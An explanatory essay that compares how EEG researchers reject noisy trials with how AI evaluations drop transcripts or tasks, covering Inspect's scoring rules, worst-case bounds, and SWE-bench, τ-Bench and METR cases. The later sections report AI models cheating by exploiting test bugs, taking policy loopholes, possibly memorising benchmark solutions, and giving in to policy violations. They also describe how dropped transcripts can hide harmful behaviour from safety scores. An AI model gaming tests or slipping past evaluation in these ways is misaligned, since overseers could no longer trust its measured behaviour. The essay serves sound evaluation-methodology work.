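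When there is no real effect, a single test at the usual threshold has a 5% chance of a significant result. If a researcher tests the data under two rejection limits and reports the better result, that chance rises to about 6% when the stricter limit removes 3% of the trials, and to about 8% when it removes 40%. So in clean recordings of adults, choosing the limit after seeing the results adds few false findings. It can add many more in noisy recordings, or when the rejected trials differ systematically from the rest.

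Zhang and Luck tried eight rejection limits on the student recordings, from 50 to 400 microvolts. The strictest removed between 25% and 45% of the trials, depending on the task. When they decoded which hand a person was about to use from brain activity, the results were significantly better than with uncleaned data at the looser limits and significantly worse at the strictest. Researchers who reported just one of these limits could have concluded that cleaning helps or that it hurts, depending on which one they chose. In most of the other cases, the limit made little difference unless it was very strict.

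Besides setting a rejection limit, researchers choose filters, reference electrodes, time windows and statistical tests, and the combinations run into the thousands, according to Šoškić's 2019 dissertation, *Evaluating ERP methodology and statistics in experiments using N400 after picture stimuli*. Šoškić reviewed how researchers had measured the N400 in healthy adults looking at pictures, then reanalysed the data from one published experiment, varying the basic choices within the range found in the literature. Šoškić concluded that some of them could affect the size of an effect and a study's power to detect it. A laboratory that fixes only its rejection limit in advance can therefore still adjust the other choices until it gets a convenient result.

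Even a fixed, public and impartial rule can introduce a bias. If a rule rejects a share *f* of the trials in one condition, and the response on those trials is smaller than on the kept trials by *d*, the reported average is too high by *f* × *d*. Suppose *d* is 2 microvolts, perhaps because tired people blink more and respond less strongly. A condition that loses 5% of its trials is then off by 0.1 microvolts, and one that loses 25% is off by 0.5. The rule has created a difference of 0.4 microvolts between the conditions, about as large as the memory effect that Salahub, Lockhart and colleagues measured. Zhang and colleagues warn that rejected trials are missing data and can produce false effects if they are not missing at random. In their own study, losses were small and similar across conditions, so the risk was low.

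Reporting the exclusion rate for each condition lets readers see when *f* is large or uneven, but they still can't determine *d*. Estimating *d* requires examining the rejected trials, where the artifact may have hidden the response.

The same limit can also be much stricter for one group than for another. One of the decoding datasets came from adults in the Baltimore area instead of students, and its noise level was almost twice as high. Zhang and Luck used limits of 150 to 500 microvolts for it, because lower ones would have left many participants with too few trials. A researcher comparing those adults with the students could use a single limit, which would remove far more data from the noisier group, or separate limits, which would mean treating the groups differently. Either could be reasonable, but the researcher should choose before seeing how the groups compare.

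### Keeping every trial

Alday and van Paridon (2021), in *Away from arbitrary thresholds*, propose replacing a fixed voltage limit with robust statistics, which reduce the influence of extreme values without removing any trials. They object that any particular limit is arbitrary and that choosing one gives researchers too much freedom. They add that a large voltage sometimes comes from the brain, and that researchers usually throw out a whole trial even if the artifact came after the response they wanted to measure.

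One artifact can distort an ordinary average because a trial's influence on it grows in proportion to its distance from the other trials. If 19 trials each show 5 microvolts and a twentieth shows 205 because of an artifact, the average is 15. A common robust method, developed by the statistician Peter Huber, caps the influence of any trial beyond a certain distance. With a cap at 10 microvolts, the estimate is about 5.5. Huber's method also has no cutoff at which a trial suddenly stops counting, whereas a rejection limit of 150 microvolts keeps a trial at 149 and discards one at 151.

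Alday and van Paridon tried robust models on data from an N400 language experiment run in virtual reality, where people move around and recordings are noisy. They made one version of the data that excluded trials whose voltage varied by more than 150 microvolts from peak to peak, and another that kept every trial. They compared the average voltage between 250 and 350 milliseconds after each stimulus. Standard models gave different estimates of the effect for the two versions, while robust models gave similar ones.

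This is an advantage, because a researcher gains little from trying several rejection limits and picking one if the answer hardly depends on the limit. But the evidence comes from one experiment and one time window. Nobody knows the true size of the effect, so both versions could give similar answers and still be wrong. Robust methods also have settings, such as the cap in the example, that a researcher could adjust after seeing the results.

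A more serious limitation is that robust methods protect only against rare artifacts. If 12 of the 20 trials in the example showed 205 microvolts and only eight showed 5, the same method would give an estimate of about 198, because it would treat the artifact as typical and the clean trials as outliers. Many participants blink on more than half of their trials, and as the button-press data showed, the timing of blinks can differ between conditions. Researchers would therefore still need to correct blinks first. A robust analysis could then reasonably replace the rejection of odd, scattered artifacts, or at least serve as a check on it. If the ordinary and robust estimates differ a lot, researchers should tell readers that the conclusion depends on a few extreme trials.

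### What authors disclose

Readers can make these checks only if papers report what the researchers did. Monroy and colleagues write that infant studies often leave out their criteria for identifying artifacts, and Šoškić concluded that the reporting of ERP methods needs to improve.

A recent review gives a somewhat better picture for one small area. Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of exercise on cognitive performance and ERP (P3, N2)*, checked 14 trials of exercise in people who were overweight or obese:

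| What the review looked for | Studies out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Number of trials kept in each condition | 12 |
| How the researchers handled artifacts | 11 |
| Time windows and electrodes specified in advance | 14 |
| Blinding of the people who assessed the outcomes | 1 |

Ten of the 14 studies also lacked a measure of signal quality, and the studies did not consistently report how they handled multiple comparisons. So most of them reported the basic facts that the ERP guidelines request, but far fewer reported what a reader needs to judge whether the researchers could have steered the result. Zhu and colleagues point out that blinding is hard in exercise studies, where participants know whether they have exercised. Even when participants can't be blinded, a laboratory can still hide the condition labels from the person who cleans the EEG.

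Fourteen studies on one topic can't represent the whole field. The perfect score for time windows also warrants caution, because researchers can call a choice "a priori" without proving when they made it.

Preregistration addresses this by recording when the rules were chosen, provided that the plan is specific enough. A useful plan includes the software tests and their limits, the minimum number of trials for keeping a participant, and what the researchers will do if one condition loses many more trials than another. If people will also inspect the data, the plan specifies who they are and how the condition labels will be hidden from them. Laboratories can follow the advice of Zhang and colleagues and tune the limits on recordings from an earlier study instead of guessing. If the new data are noisier than expected, the researchers may have good reason to change a limit. They can then report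 the result under both limits to show how much the change mattered.

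## How much can leaving transcripts out change a reported score?

ERP researchers discard trials on purpose, but an AI evaluation can leave a transcript out of the score without anyone deciding to, because the software averages only the available grades.

### How a transcript drops out

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a convenient example because its documentation describes what happens to each attempt. A program called a scorer grades the attempt, sometimes using a second model, called the grader.

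UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* describes three possible outcomes when an attempt is scored. If the scorer returns a verdict, it counts towards the average. If the scorer crashes, Inspect records an error and no score. If the scorer finishes without a verdict, for example because the grader's reply contains no recognisable grade, Inspect marks the attempt as unscored and leaves it out of the average.

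The documentation works through a run of four attempts:

| Attempt | What happened | Counts in the average? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right answer | Yes, as 1 |
| 2 | Wrong answer | Yes, as 0 |
| 3 | Error during scoring | No |
| 4 | Grader's verdict unreadable | No |

Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, which is one right answer out of two. If attempt 3 had broken down earlier, while the model was still working, Inspect could use its `score_on_error` option to grade whatever the model had produced by then. If that was wrong, the accuracy would be 1/3. Counting attempt 4 as a failure too would give 1/4, and counting attempts 3 and 4 as passes would give 3/4.

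When the model under test doesn't follow the required answer format, Inspect's built-in scorers mark the attempt wrong and keep it in the denominator, but when the grader doesn't follow its own required format, the attempt is left out of the denominator.

A scorer can also return nothing. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* recommends this for tasks outside the scorer's scope, such as an essay question that reaches a scorer for computer code. Inspect then creates no score and leaves the attempt out of its count of unscored attempts. If a faulty scorer returns nothing for a transcript it should have graded, that count won't show that the transcript is missing.

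The unscored count can also be too low when evaluators run each task several times. By default, Inspect averages the attempts at each task before it counts unscored tasks. A task with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt therefore gets full marks, and the summary lists one scored task and no unscored ones. The lost attempt appears only in the detailed log.

Researchers can also exclude transcripts after scoring, when they collect logs for further analysis. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) use a one-line filter to remove incomplete runs, which leaves 1,247 transcripts of four models attempting 15 hacking exercises. They don't say how many runs the filter removed. They advise researchers to decide, based on the goals of the analysis, whether to exclude incomplete logs, fill in missing values or use the logs as they are.

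*Running scans*, a software guide from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes a filter that keeps only transcripts above a chosen score. The filter is useful for finding out how often successful agents cheated, but that rate may be very different from the cheating rate among all attempts.

### Error limits and retries

Inspect's main safeguard is an error limit. By default, the whole evaluation stops at the first error, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*. This is impractical when running thousands of attempts over an unreliable connection, so evaluators can raise the limit. With `fail_on_error=0.1`, the evaluation continues as long as no more than 10% of attempts have errors. Inspect doesn't score the failed attempts, but it displays a warning about them.

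The limit covers only errors. Inspect treats an attempt with an unreadable verdict as having finished normally, so a grader could fail on half of the transcripts without triggering the limit.

Inspect normally treats a refusal as part of the attempt and grades what the agent produced. Another setting lets evaluators treat refusals as errors, which by default removes them from the denominator. On a hacking test, a refusal counts as a failure when measuring skill but as good behaviour when measuring safety, so removing refusals would raise both the pass rate and the measured rate of harmful compliance.

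Evaluators often rerun a broken attempt instead of dropping it. UK AISI warns that this can favour some inputs over others. If a bug makes the agent crash only on certain tasks, those tasks get extra attempts. It therefore recommends checking afterwards whether the retried attempts scored differently from the rest.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 40% of attempts, gives a wrong answer in 30% and crashes in the other 30%. If crashes count as failures, its pass rate is 40%. If the evaluator drops the crashes, the pass rate rises to 40/70, or 57%. If the evaluator instead reruns each crashed attempt until it finishes, the expected pass rate is also 57%, but no attempts are missing from the results, so readers can't tell from the denominator that crashes were left out.

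If the crashes came from the evaluator's own servers and had nothing to do with the agent, 57% is the better estimate. In that case, retrying the crashed runs is better than dropping them, because every task keeps its planned weight in the average.

A complete set of results can require many reruns. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents optimise software, includes three scored runs for each of eight agents on each of 32 tasks, or 768 runs in total. The evaluators left out another 349 runs that broke down or lacked a usable grade, and 65 valid runs that were not among the three most recent for their agent and task. They give the number of excluded runs for each cause, and they selected runs by completion time and status, not by score.

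### How far the score moves

Let *d* be the share of transcripts that drop out, *r* the average score of those that remain, and *q* the average score the dropped ones would have received. The average over all transcripts is (1 − *d*)*r* + *dq*. The evaluator reports *r*, so the error is

*r* − [(1 − *d*)*r* + *dq*] = *d*(*r* − *q*)

This is the same calculation as for rejected ERP trials, and survey researchers use it for people who don't respond. Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, give an example in which respondents spend an average of $201 on clothing in three months:

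| Share who don't respond | Average spending of those who don't respond | Error in the survey's average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $228 | $1.35 too low |
| 5% | $501 | $15 too low |
| 40% | $228 | $10.80 too low |
| 40% | $501 | $120 too low |

Losing 5% of people who are very different from the rest biases the result more here than losing 40% who are fairly similar. A low exclusion rate is therefore reassuring only if the dropped transcripts can't be very different from the ones that were kept.

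When evaluators compare two models, the errors cancel only if *d*(*r* − *q*) is the same for both. Suppose model A passes 50% of its graded attempts and model B passes 48%. All of model B's attempts were graded, but 20% of model A's were left out, and all of those would have been failures. Over all attempts, model A passes 40%, so it should rank below model B.

### When the loss is harmless

If the dropped transcripts are a random subset, *q* equals *r* on average, so dropping them introduces no bias. It only reduces precision, and losing 4% of the transcripts raises the standard error by about 2%.

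Statisticians call such data *missing completely at random*. *Power difference in a χ2 test vs generalized linear mixed model* gives the example of a researcher who loses part of a data set in a computer crash. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of what influences AI models' behaviour, makes a fairly convincing case that its data were lost in this way. About 6% of attempts failed, and the researchers traced over 95% of the errors to outside infrastructure, such as the step that fetches the key for contacting the model. The failures came in bursts during which every new attempt failed, so most of them probably happened before the model had written anything.

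*Missing at random* is a weaker condition. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random*, explain it with medical records. Doctors measure blood pressure less often in young, healthy people, who tend to have lower blood pressure, so the average of the recorded values is too high. But people of the same age and health may have similar blood pressure whether or not a doctor recorded it. If so, researchers can remove the bias by estimating the average within each group and weighting each group by its share of all patients.

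The same correction can work for AI evaluations. Suppose a model passes 80% of 50 attempts at easy tasks and 20% of 50 attempts at hard tasks, for a full score of 50%. Hard tasks take longer, and a server fault deletes half of those attempts at random. That leaves 45 passes in 75 attempts, or 60%. If the evaluator calculates the two pass rates separately and gives them equal weight, the score is 50% again.

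Reweighting needs at least some surviving grades in every group. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese language model, the grader refused to score two of the six safety questions, whatever the answer. The safety average therefore covered only four questions, and no reweighting could recover the other two. The developers noticed this and added the number of graded questions to their results.

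The most troublesome data are *missing not at random*, meaning the chance of losing a value depends on the value itself, even among otherwise similar cases. Chaplin and Dwan (2024), in *Intention‐to‐treat analyses and missing outcome data*, give the example of patients who leave a migraine study because they think the treatment isn't working. In an AI evaluation, an agent might delete the files the scorer needs, or a grader might refuse to discuss the most harmful transcripts. Inspect's built-in grading code marks an attempt as unscored if it finds no grade in the grader's reply, so a refusal can remove a harmful transcript from the average.

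Graders also differ in what they refuse. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how the wording of instructions affects AI graders, found that one grader declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none when given the same prompts.

Bhaskaran and Smeeth point out that nobody can tell from a data set whether its values are missing at random, because the answer depends on the unobserved values. AI evaluators often have an advantage over medical researchers because they can read the dropped transcripts. They may not need to read many. Groves and Couper calculate that in the worst of their four survey cases, following up with only seven people who didn't respond could detect the bias. In the mildest case, it would take 20,408. So a small check can catch the most damaging losses, though it may miss a small bias.

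### A safety example

Suppose an evaluator runs a model 1,000 times and it does something harmful in 12 of the transcripts, a rate of 1.2%. If the evaluator leaves out 40 transcripts (4%), including nine of the harmful ones, the reported rate falls by about three quarters, to three in 960, or 0.31%.

In the formula, *r* is 0.31% and *q* is 9/40, or 22.5%. The error is 0.04 × (0.31% − 22.5%), or about −0.89 percentage points. This is larger than the 0.31% the evaluator reports, though it would be a small error in an ordinary pass rate.

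A typical capability score is much less sensitive to missing transcripts. If the model had passed 500 of the 1,000 attempts and the evaluator dropped 40 failures, the score would rise from 50% to 52.1%. Evaluators used to capability tests may therefore underestimate how much losing 4% of transcripts can change a safety test's score.

It is implausible that so many harmful transcripts were lost by chance. A random selection of 40 transcripts would include about 0.5 harmful ones on average, and the chance of including nine or more is below one in ten billion. This could have happened without anyone cheating, for example if the grader refused to judge those transcripts or the model's harmful actions broke the test environment.

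Ordinary error bars don't account for missing transcripts either, because they cover only chance variation among the graded ones. For pass/fail scores, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* recommends the Wilson interval, which works well for rates near zero. If 3 of 960 graded transcripts are harmful and another 40 were left out, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0.11% to 0.91%. This excludes the 1.2% that the evaluator would have measured from all 1,000.

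### The worst case

A reader who knows only *r* and *d* can still put limits on the full score. For pass/fail grades, *q* can't be lower than 0 or higher than 1. Putting those two values into (1 − *d*)*r* + *dq* gives

(1 − *d*)*r* ≤ full score ≤ (1 − *d*)*r* + *d*

In the safety example, the lower limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, if none of the dropped transcripts was harmful. The upper limit is 43/1,000, or 4.3%, if all of them were. Readers can calculate both limits from the counts alone, without seeing the transcripts. If the highest acceptable rate is 1%, the reported 0.31% isn't enough to show that the model meets it, because the rate across all 1,000 transcripts could be as high as 4.3%.

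*Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives the general form of these limits. They assume nothing about why the data are missing, and the gap between them always equals the share that is missing. Some statisticians have found this kind of calculation too pessimistic. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts that William Cochran helped propose a related worst-case method for surveys in 1954 but later decided its results were too large to be useful. Manski thinks researchers with wide limits should accept weaker conclusions than they would like. Adding assumptions can narrow the limits, but it makes the conclusions less credible.

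How useful the limits are depends mostly on how many attempts are missing. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, 11 of the 2,073 attempts in a set of additional experiments went unscored, so the limits on the overall pass rate would be only about half a percentage point apart. In an analysis of how agents fail, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) filtered out about 27% of attempts as infrastructure errors, so the limits would be about 27 points apart. The true score is unlikely to be at either limit, but a reader would need evidence about the missing attempts to say where it falls between them.

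The limits can also show whether one model did better than another. Suppose model A passes 60% of its graded attempts, model B passes 55%, and each has lost 3% of its attempts. Over all attempts, model A passed at least 58.2% and model B at most 56.4%, so model A did better whatever happened in the missing ones. If each has lost 10%, which `fail_on_error=0.1` would allow, model A may have passed as few as 54% and model B as many as 59.5%, so model B may have done better.

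Evaluators can narrow the range by grading some of the missing transcripts by hand. If someone reads 20 of the 40 in the safety example and finds four harmful ones, the range shrinks from 0.3–4.3% to 0.7–2.7%. *JudgeSense* gives worst-case limits next to its main estimates to allow for graders that refuse, and these limits are wide where refusals are common.

An ERP reader learns much less from an exclusion count. Manski shows that without assumptions, the data put no limits on an average when the missing values could be any size. Voltages have no natural minimum and maximum like 0 and 1. A reader who learns that a laboratory rejected 4% of trials can't calculate a worst case without first assuming how large the brain's response on those trials could have been. If the reader guesses that it could differ from the response on the other trials by up to 20 microvolts, the average could be wrong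 by up to 0.8 microvolts.

### One transcript can't swamp the average

ERP researchers reject trials partly because a single large artifact can ruin an average. Pass/fail grading of AI transcripts avoids this problem because each transcript counts as 0 or 1. Regrading or removing one of *N* transcripts therefore changes the score by at most 1/*N*, or two percentage points when there are 50 transcripts.

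An evaluator should therefore have evidence that a transcript doesn't measure what the test is meant to measure before excluding it, perhaps because the model never received the task. Being an outlier doesn't justify exclusion. Keeping a few invalid transcripts changes a typical capability score only slightly. If 2% of attempts are broken and count as failures, a model that would otherwise score 50% scores 49%.

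A change of 1/*N* can still be important when the behaviour is rare. If a model causes harm once in 1,000 attempts, removing that transcript lowers the measured rate from 0.1% to zero. The strangest transcript in a safety evaluation may be the evaluator's most important finding, whereas a 500-microvolt trial in an ERP study almost certainly reflects a loose electrode or a movement and reveals little about the brain.

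### Counting everyone who started

Medical researchers have a similar problem when patients drop out of a trial. If patients who don't benefit from a drug stop taking it, and researchers analyse only those who continue, the drug looks better than it is. The widely recommended remedy is intention-to-treat analysis. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, part of the main guideline for reporting randomised trials, defines this as including everyone randomly assigned to a treatment and keeping each person in their assigned group. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but losing patients selectively can undo that.

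Models in an AI evaluation are comparable because they attempt the same tasks the same number of times. Keeping every planned attempt in the denominator is therefore the equivalent of intention-to-treat. Averaging only the graded attempts corresponds to what Chaplin and Dwan call a complete-case analysis, which includes only people with known outcomes.

Missing attempts that are kept in the score still need a grade. A simple choice is to count them all as failures. *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of how well agents analyse biological data, does this for attempts that crash or go missing, and its developers call the rule conservative. *From Evidence to Action* does the same when it compares different kinds of agent software. *InfraBench* (2026), which tests how agents manage computer systems, gives zero to an attempt that leaves the system too damaged to grade. It allows retries without penalty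 only if the setup fails before the attempt begins.

Counting missing attempts as failures is a cautious way to measure how useful a model is, but the equivalent rule on a test of harmful behaviour, counting them as harmless, can be the least cautious option. In the safety example, entering a zero for each of the 40 missing transcripts gives a harmful rate of 3/1,000, or 0.30%, slightly lower than the 0.31% that comes from dropping them. Counting them as harmful is the cautious choice and gives 4.3%. *From Evidence to Action* partly guards against scoring missing runs as harmless with a rule that an unscored run is not evidence that the agent refused or rightly did nothing. The same problem arises in tests of dangerous skills, where failure is the reassuring result.

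Even on an ordinary capability test, the same rule for handling crashed runs can lower an agent's score on one measure and improve it on another. *SpatialBench* counts a crashed run as a failure for accuracy and records the agent's steps, time and cost up to the crash. If those figures enter the averages, an agent that crashes early looks quick and cheap.

Medical trials that report an "intention-to-treat" analysis can still have missing data. *Inconsistent Definitions for Intention-To-Treat in Relation to Missing Outcome Data* reports that surveys found missing outcomes in up to 75% of such trials, and that researchers handled them in various ways. An AI evaluator who claims to have counted every attempt should also state what grade the missing ones received. When only a few outcomes are missing, the CONSORT guidance accepts an analysis of the known ones if the reason for the loss is plausible.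 Researchers can then test how much the result would change if their assumption about the missing outcomes were wrong. For a pass/fail evaluation, the simplest test is to calculate the worst-case limits.

The best main score also depends on what the reader wants to know. A business choosing an agent cares how often it finishes the jobs it starts, so the score should count crashes. But a reader asking whether a model has a dangerous skill wants to know what it can do when the software works, and an attempt that ended before the model received the task provides no evidence of that.

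## What happened when published evaluations left out runs or tasks?

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and reported a score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents. Two days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and reported 74.9% on the same test. But Anthropic's score was based on 500 tasks and OpenAI's on 477, so readers could not tell from the two percentages alone which model had done better.

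### Coding tasks that would not run

Each SWE-bench task starts from a real problem reported in an open-source Python project. The model receives the report and the project's code and has to fix the problem. Tests that the model can't see then check whether the fix works and whether it has broken anything else, and the model's code must pass all of them.

Everyone who uses SWE-bench Verified starts from tasks that OpenAI has already filtered. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench were vague or had tests that rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers checking each one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the resulting set of 500.

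Running the tests means rebuilding old versions of each project, and this sometimes fails. The research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark itself, gives two typical causes in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*: tests that need internet access, and projects that don't work with the versions of other software listed for the task. Evaluators with different computer systems lost different numbers of tasks:

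| Evaluator | Tasks scored | Tasks left out | Gap between the worst-case limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for GPT-5 | 477 | 23 | 4.6 points |
| Epoch AI | 484 | 16 | 3.2 points |
| Anthropic, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | 11 | 2.2 points |
| Anthropic, for later models | 500 | 0 | None |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) names all 23 omitted tasks, so anyone can check them. It says in one place that the problems "could not run" on OpenAI's infrastructure, and in another that their solutions "did not reliably pass" there. Those solutions are probably the original human fixes. If so, the exclusion rule depends on OpenAI's computers and not on GPT-5's performance, much like a rule that discards an ERP trial because an electrode has come loose.

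It is also unlikely that anyone picked the 23 omitted tasks after seeing GPT-5's results. OpenAI had already left out 23 tasks when it reported the score of an earlier model, GPT-4.1, and its main GPT-5 announcement describes the remaining 477 as a "fixed subset".

For GPT-4.1, OpenAI also published a worst-case score, which would be 52.1% instead of 54.6% if all the omitted tasks counted as failures. The developers' post on GPT-5 gives no such figure. GPT-5 solved about 357 of its 477 tasks, so its score over all 500 would be 71.5% if it failed every omitted task and 76.1% if it solved every one.

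Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% lies inside that range. GPT-5 would have needed to solve 16 of the 23 omitted tasks, or 70%, to finish ahead. It solved 75% of the others, so it might well have done this, but the published scores can't confirm it. The lead was tiny in any case. If the tasks are a sample of coding problems in general, the standard error of a score near 75% on 500 tasks is about two percentage points, five times the difference between the models.

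Epoch AI checked whether excluding 16 tasks from its own evaluation mattered. The smaller model GPT-5 Mini had scored 59.9% on a public leaderboard that used all 500 tasks. Without the 16, it would have scored 59.8%, which implies that it solved about ten of them, roughly the same share as of the rest. Epoch AI adds that 11 of the 16 had each been solved in at least one leaderboard run, so most of them were solvable.

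The check covers one model and Epoch AI's list of tasks, which was shorter than OpenAI's. It is still the right kind of check, because it uses real results on the missing tasks from someone whose computers could run them. It suggests the exclusions did little harm here, although they could in theory have moved a score by several points.

Data Phoenix, a news site, reported that the 489 tasks used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the ones compatible with Anthropic's infrastructure. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic later fixed the remaining tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* (2025) reports results on the full set and notes that OpenAI's scores use only 477 tasks. Repaired tasks stay in the denominator, so nobody has to guess how the model would have done on them.

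### Why OpenAI gave up on the benchmark

By early 2026, the tasks OpenAI had kept were a much bigger concern than the 23 missing ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and gave two reasons.

The first was faulty tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for extra features that the model had no reason to add.

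The second reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. OpenAI tested models from three companies and found that each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks.

The audit could find only tests that rejected good code, because the engineers started from tasks that o3 often failed. They did not check the other 362 tasks for tests that accepted bad code. If OpenAI had dropped the 82 faulty tasks and recalculated, the best score at the time, 80.9%, could have risen by up to 16 points, without an equally thorough search for errors that had inflated it. OpenAI avoided this by abandoning the whole benchmark.

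Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a score of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5 as of September 2026. If that covers all 500 tasks, the model failed only about 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers found faulty in their audit. The model may have memorized the solutions, as OpenAI feared, or some of the tasks may have been fairer than the engineers thought. The score alone doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that strong models can fail a task for a long time even though it is possible to pass.

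### Airline tasks with faulty answers

In the second case, the omission changed the result much more. τ-Bench Airline, from the company Sierra, has 50 tasks that test whether an agent can work in customer service. A second model plays a customer who wants to change a booking or get a refund. The agent talks to the customer, looks up and edits records in a database, and has to follow the airline's written policy.

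In Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, the researchers studied transcripts from agents built on 13 models. They used a strict score called pass^5, which estimates how often an agent would succeed at the same task five times out of five. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* attempts at a task, its score for that task is

C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5)

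where C(*a*, 5) is the number of ways to choose five attempts from *a*. With exactly five attempts, the task scores 1 if all of them succeed and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over tasks. The measure punishes inconsistency: an agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt has only a 33% chance of five successes in a row.

The researchers concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty. Nine had an answer key that conflicted with the airline's policy, for example by requiring a cancellation that the policy forbids. Eight had ambiguous instructions. The other eight had database or grading errors, including a tool that was supposed to upgrade a passenger's cabin but changed only the price. When the researchers removed all 25, the average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. They said the original benchmark had hidden this capability.

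Another explanation is possible. An average score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is equivalent to passing 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on 25 tasks is equivalent to passing 10.0. The number of tasks passed hardly changed, and the score nearly doubled because the number of tasks halved. The average agent had passed the equivalent of only 0.4 of the 25 removed tasks.

Broken tasks would produce this pattern, since nobody can reliably pass a task with a wrong answer key, but so would removing tasks because agents failed them. If an agent passes 10 of 50 fair tasks and evaluators delete 25 of its failures, its score also rises from 20% to 40%. The increase is therefore no evidence that the removed tasks were faulty.

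The researchers began by looking for tasks on which fewer than 5% of all attempts succeeded and on which more capable agents did relatively worse. These are sensible criteria for finding faults, but they depend entirely on outcomes. The researchers used what they found to write instructions for two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and then checked each task themselves.

Kirgis and colleagues describe the judges' work in two ways that are hard to reconcile. In their main account, the judges received the transcript and the answer key without the grade. In the appendix, the judges reviewed only failed attempts, and their first instruction was to stop if the attempt was not marked as a failure. If the appendix is right, the judges knew the outcome and could not have found faults that let an agent pass when it should have failed.

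Better evidence comes from a team at Amazon, which had separately looked for faults in the same benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues discovered this only after finishing their own analysis. They compared their list with Amazon's and with those of the two AI judges:

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Of these, also on the researchers' list of 25 | Same verdict as the researchers, out of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
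| Amazon team | 24 | 20 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 23 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 24 | 40 |

The two human teams agreed fairly well. Their Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement measure Monroy and colleagues used for infant brain recordings, was about 0.64. That is much higher than the 0.38 among the three ERP researchers in that study, but slightly below the usual minimum of 0.67. The AI judges flagged many tasks that the human teams considered sound, so relying on the judges alone would have removed about two thirds of the benchmark.

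A more cautious analysis would remove only the 20 tasks on both human teams' lists. That would leave 30 tasks and the equivalent of 10.0 to 10.4 passes, for an average score of 33% to 35%, which preserves most of the increase. The original score probably understated what the agents could do, but the claim that it "doubled" depends on five tasks that careful reviewers disagreed about.

The 40% also describes only the remaining tasks, and corrected versions of the other 25 might be harder or easier. Evaluators can sometimes fix a wrong answer key and regrade the old transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues mention two tests on which grading problems had lowered scores. A scoring bug led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on METR's HCAST tasks, and overly strict limits on numerical answers led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. When the grader is wrong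 but the transcript is sound, regrading is better than exclusion. An ambiguous instruction is harder to repair, because the agent would need to attempt the task again.

People sometimes disagree about whether the grader was wrong. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes two of Anthropic's descriptions of how that model handled tasks in a newer version of the airline test. The customer wanted a change that the policy ruled out, and the model found an indirect way to provide it. This was graded as a failure because the benchmark's correct response was a refusal. Anthropic praised the model's "creative problem solving" in its announcement, but called the same behaviour "loophole exploitation" in its more technical account. Someone who accepted the first description might remove the task as unfair, while someone who accepted the second would keep it as a failure and might also count it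 in a behaviour evaluation.

Removing a task from a capability score can affect a safety measure too. Kirgis and colleagues also measured how often customers persuaded agents to break the airline's policy. They used 13 of the 25 tasks they had kept, all ones in which the customer pushes for an exception. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two had similar pass^5 scores. An agent can also grant an improper refund in a task whose answer key is wrong, so some transcripts from the excluded tasks may have contained usable evidence about persuasion.

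The study's disclosure is very good. It gives both scores, lists the alleged fault in every removed task, shows which reviewers disagreed and publishes the judges' instructions, so readers can use its data to question its conclusion.

### Three ways to count a cheating attempt

In the third case, the treatment of disputed attempts changed METR's estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, there were over 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person needs, so the figure doesn't measure how long the model itself can run.

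The model often cheated. METR uses this word when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or by doing something that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR therefore calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
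|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

News reports presented these as competing results. The technology news site eWeek (2026) wrote of "three very different scores". METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement. Only the 71-hour figure comes from an exclusion, since the other two keep every attempt and change the grading.

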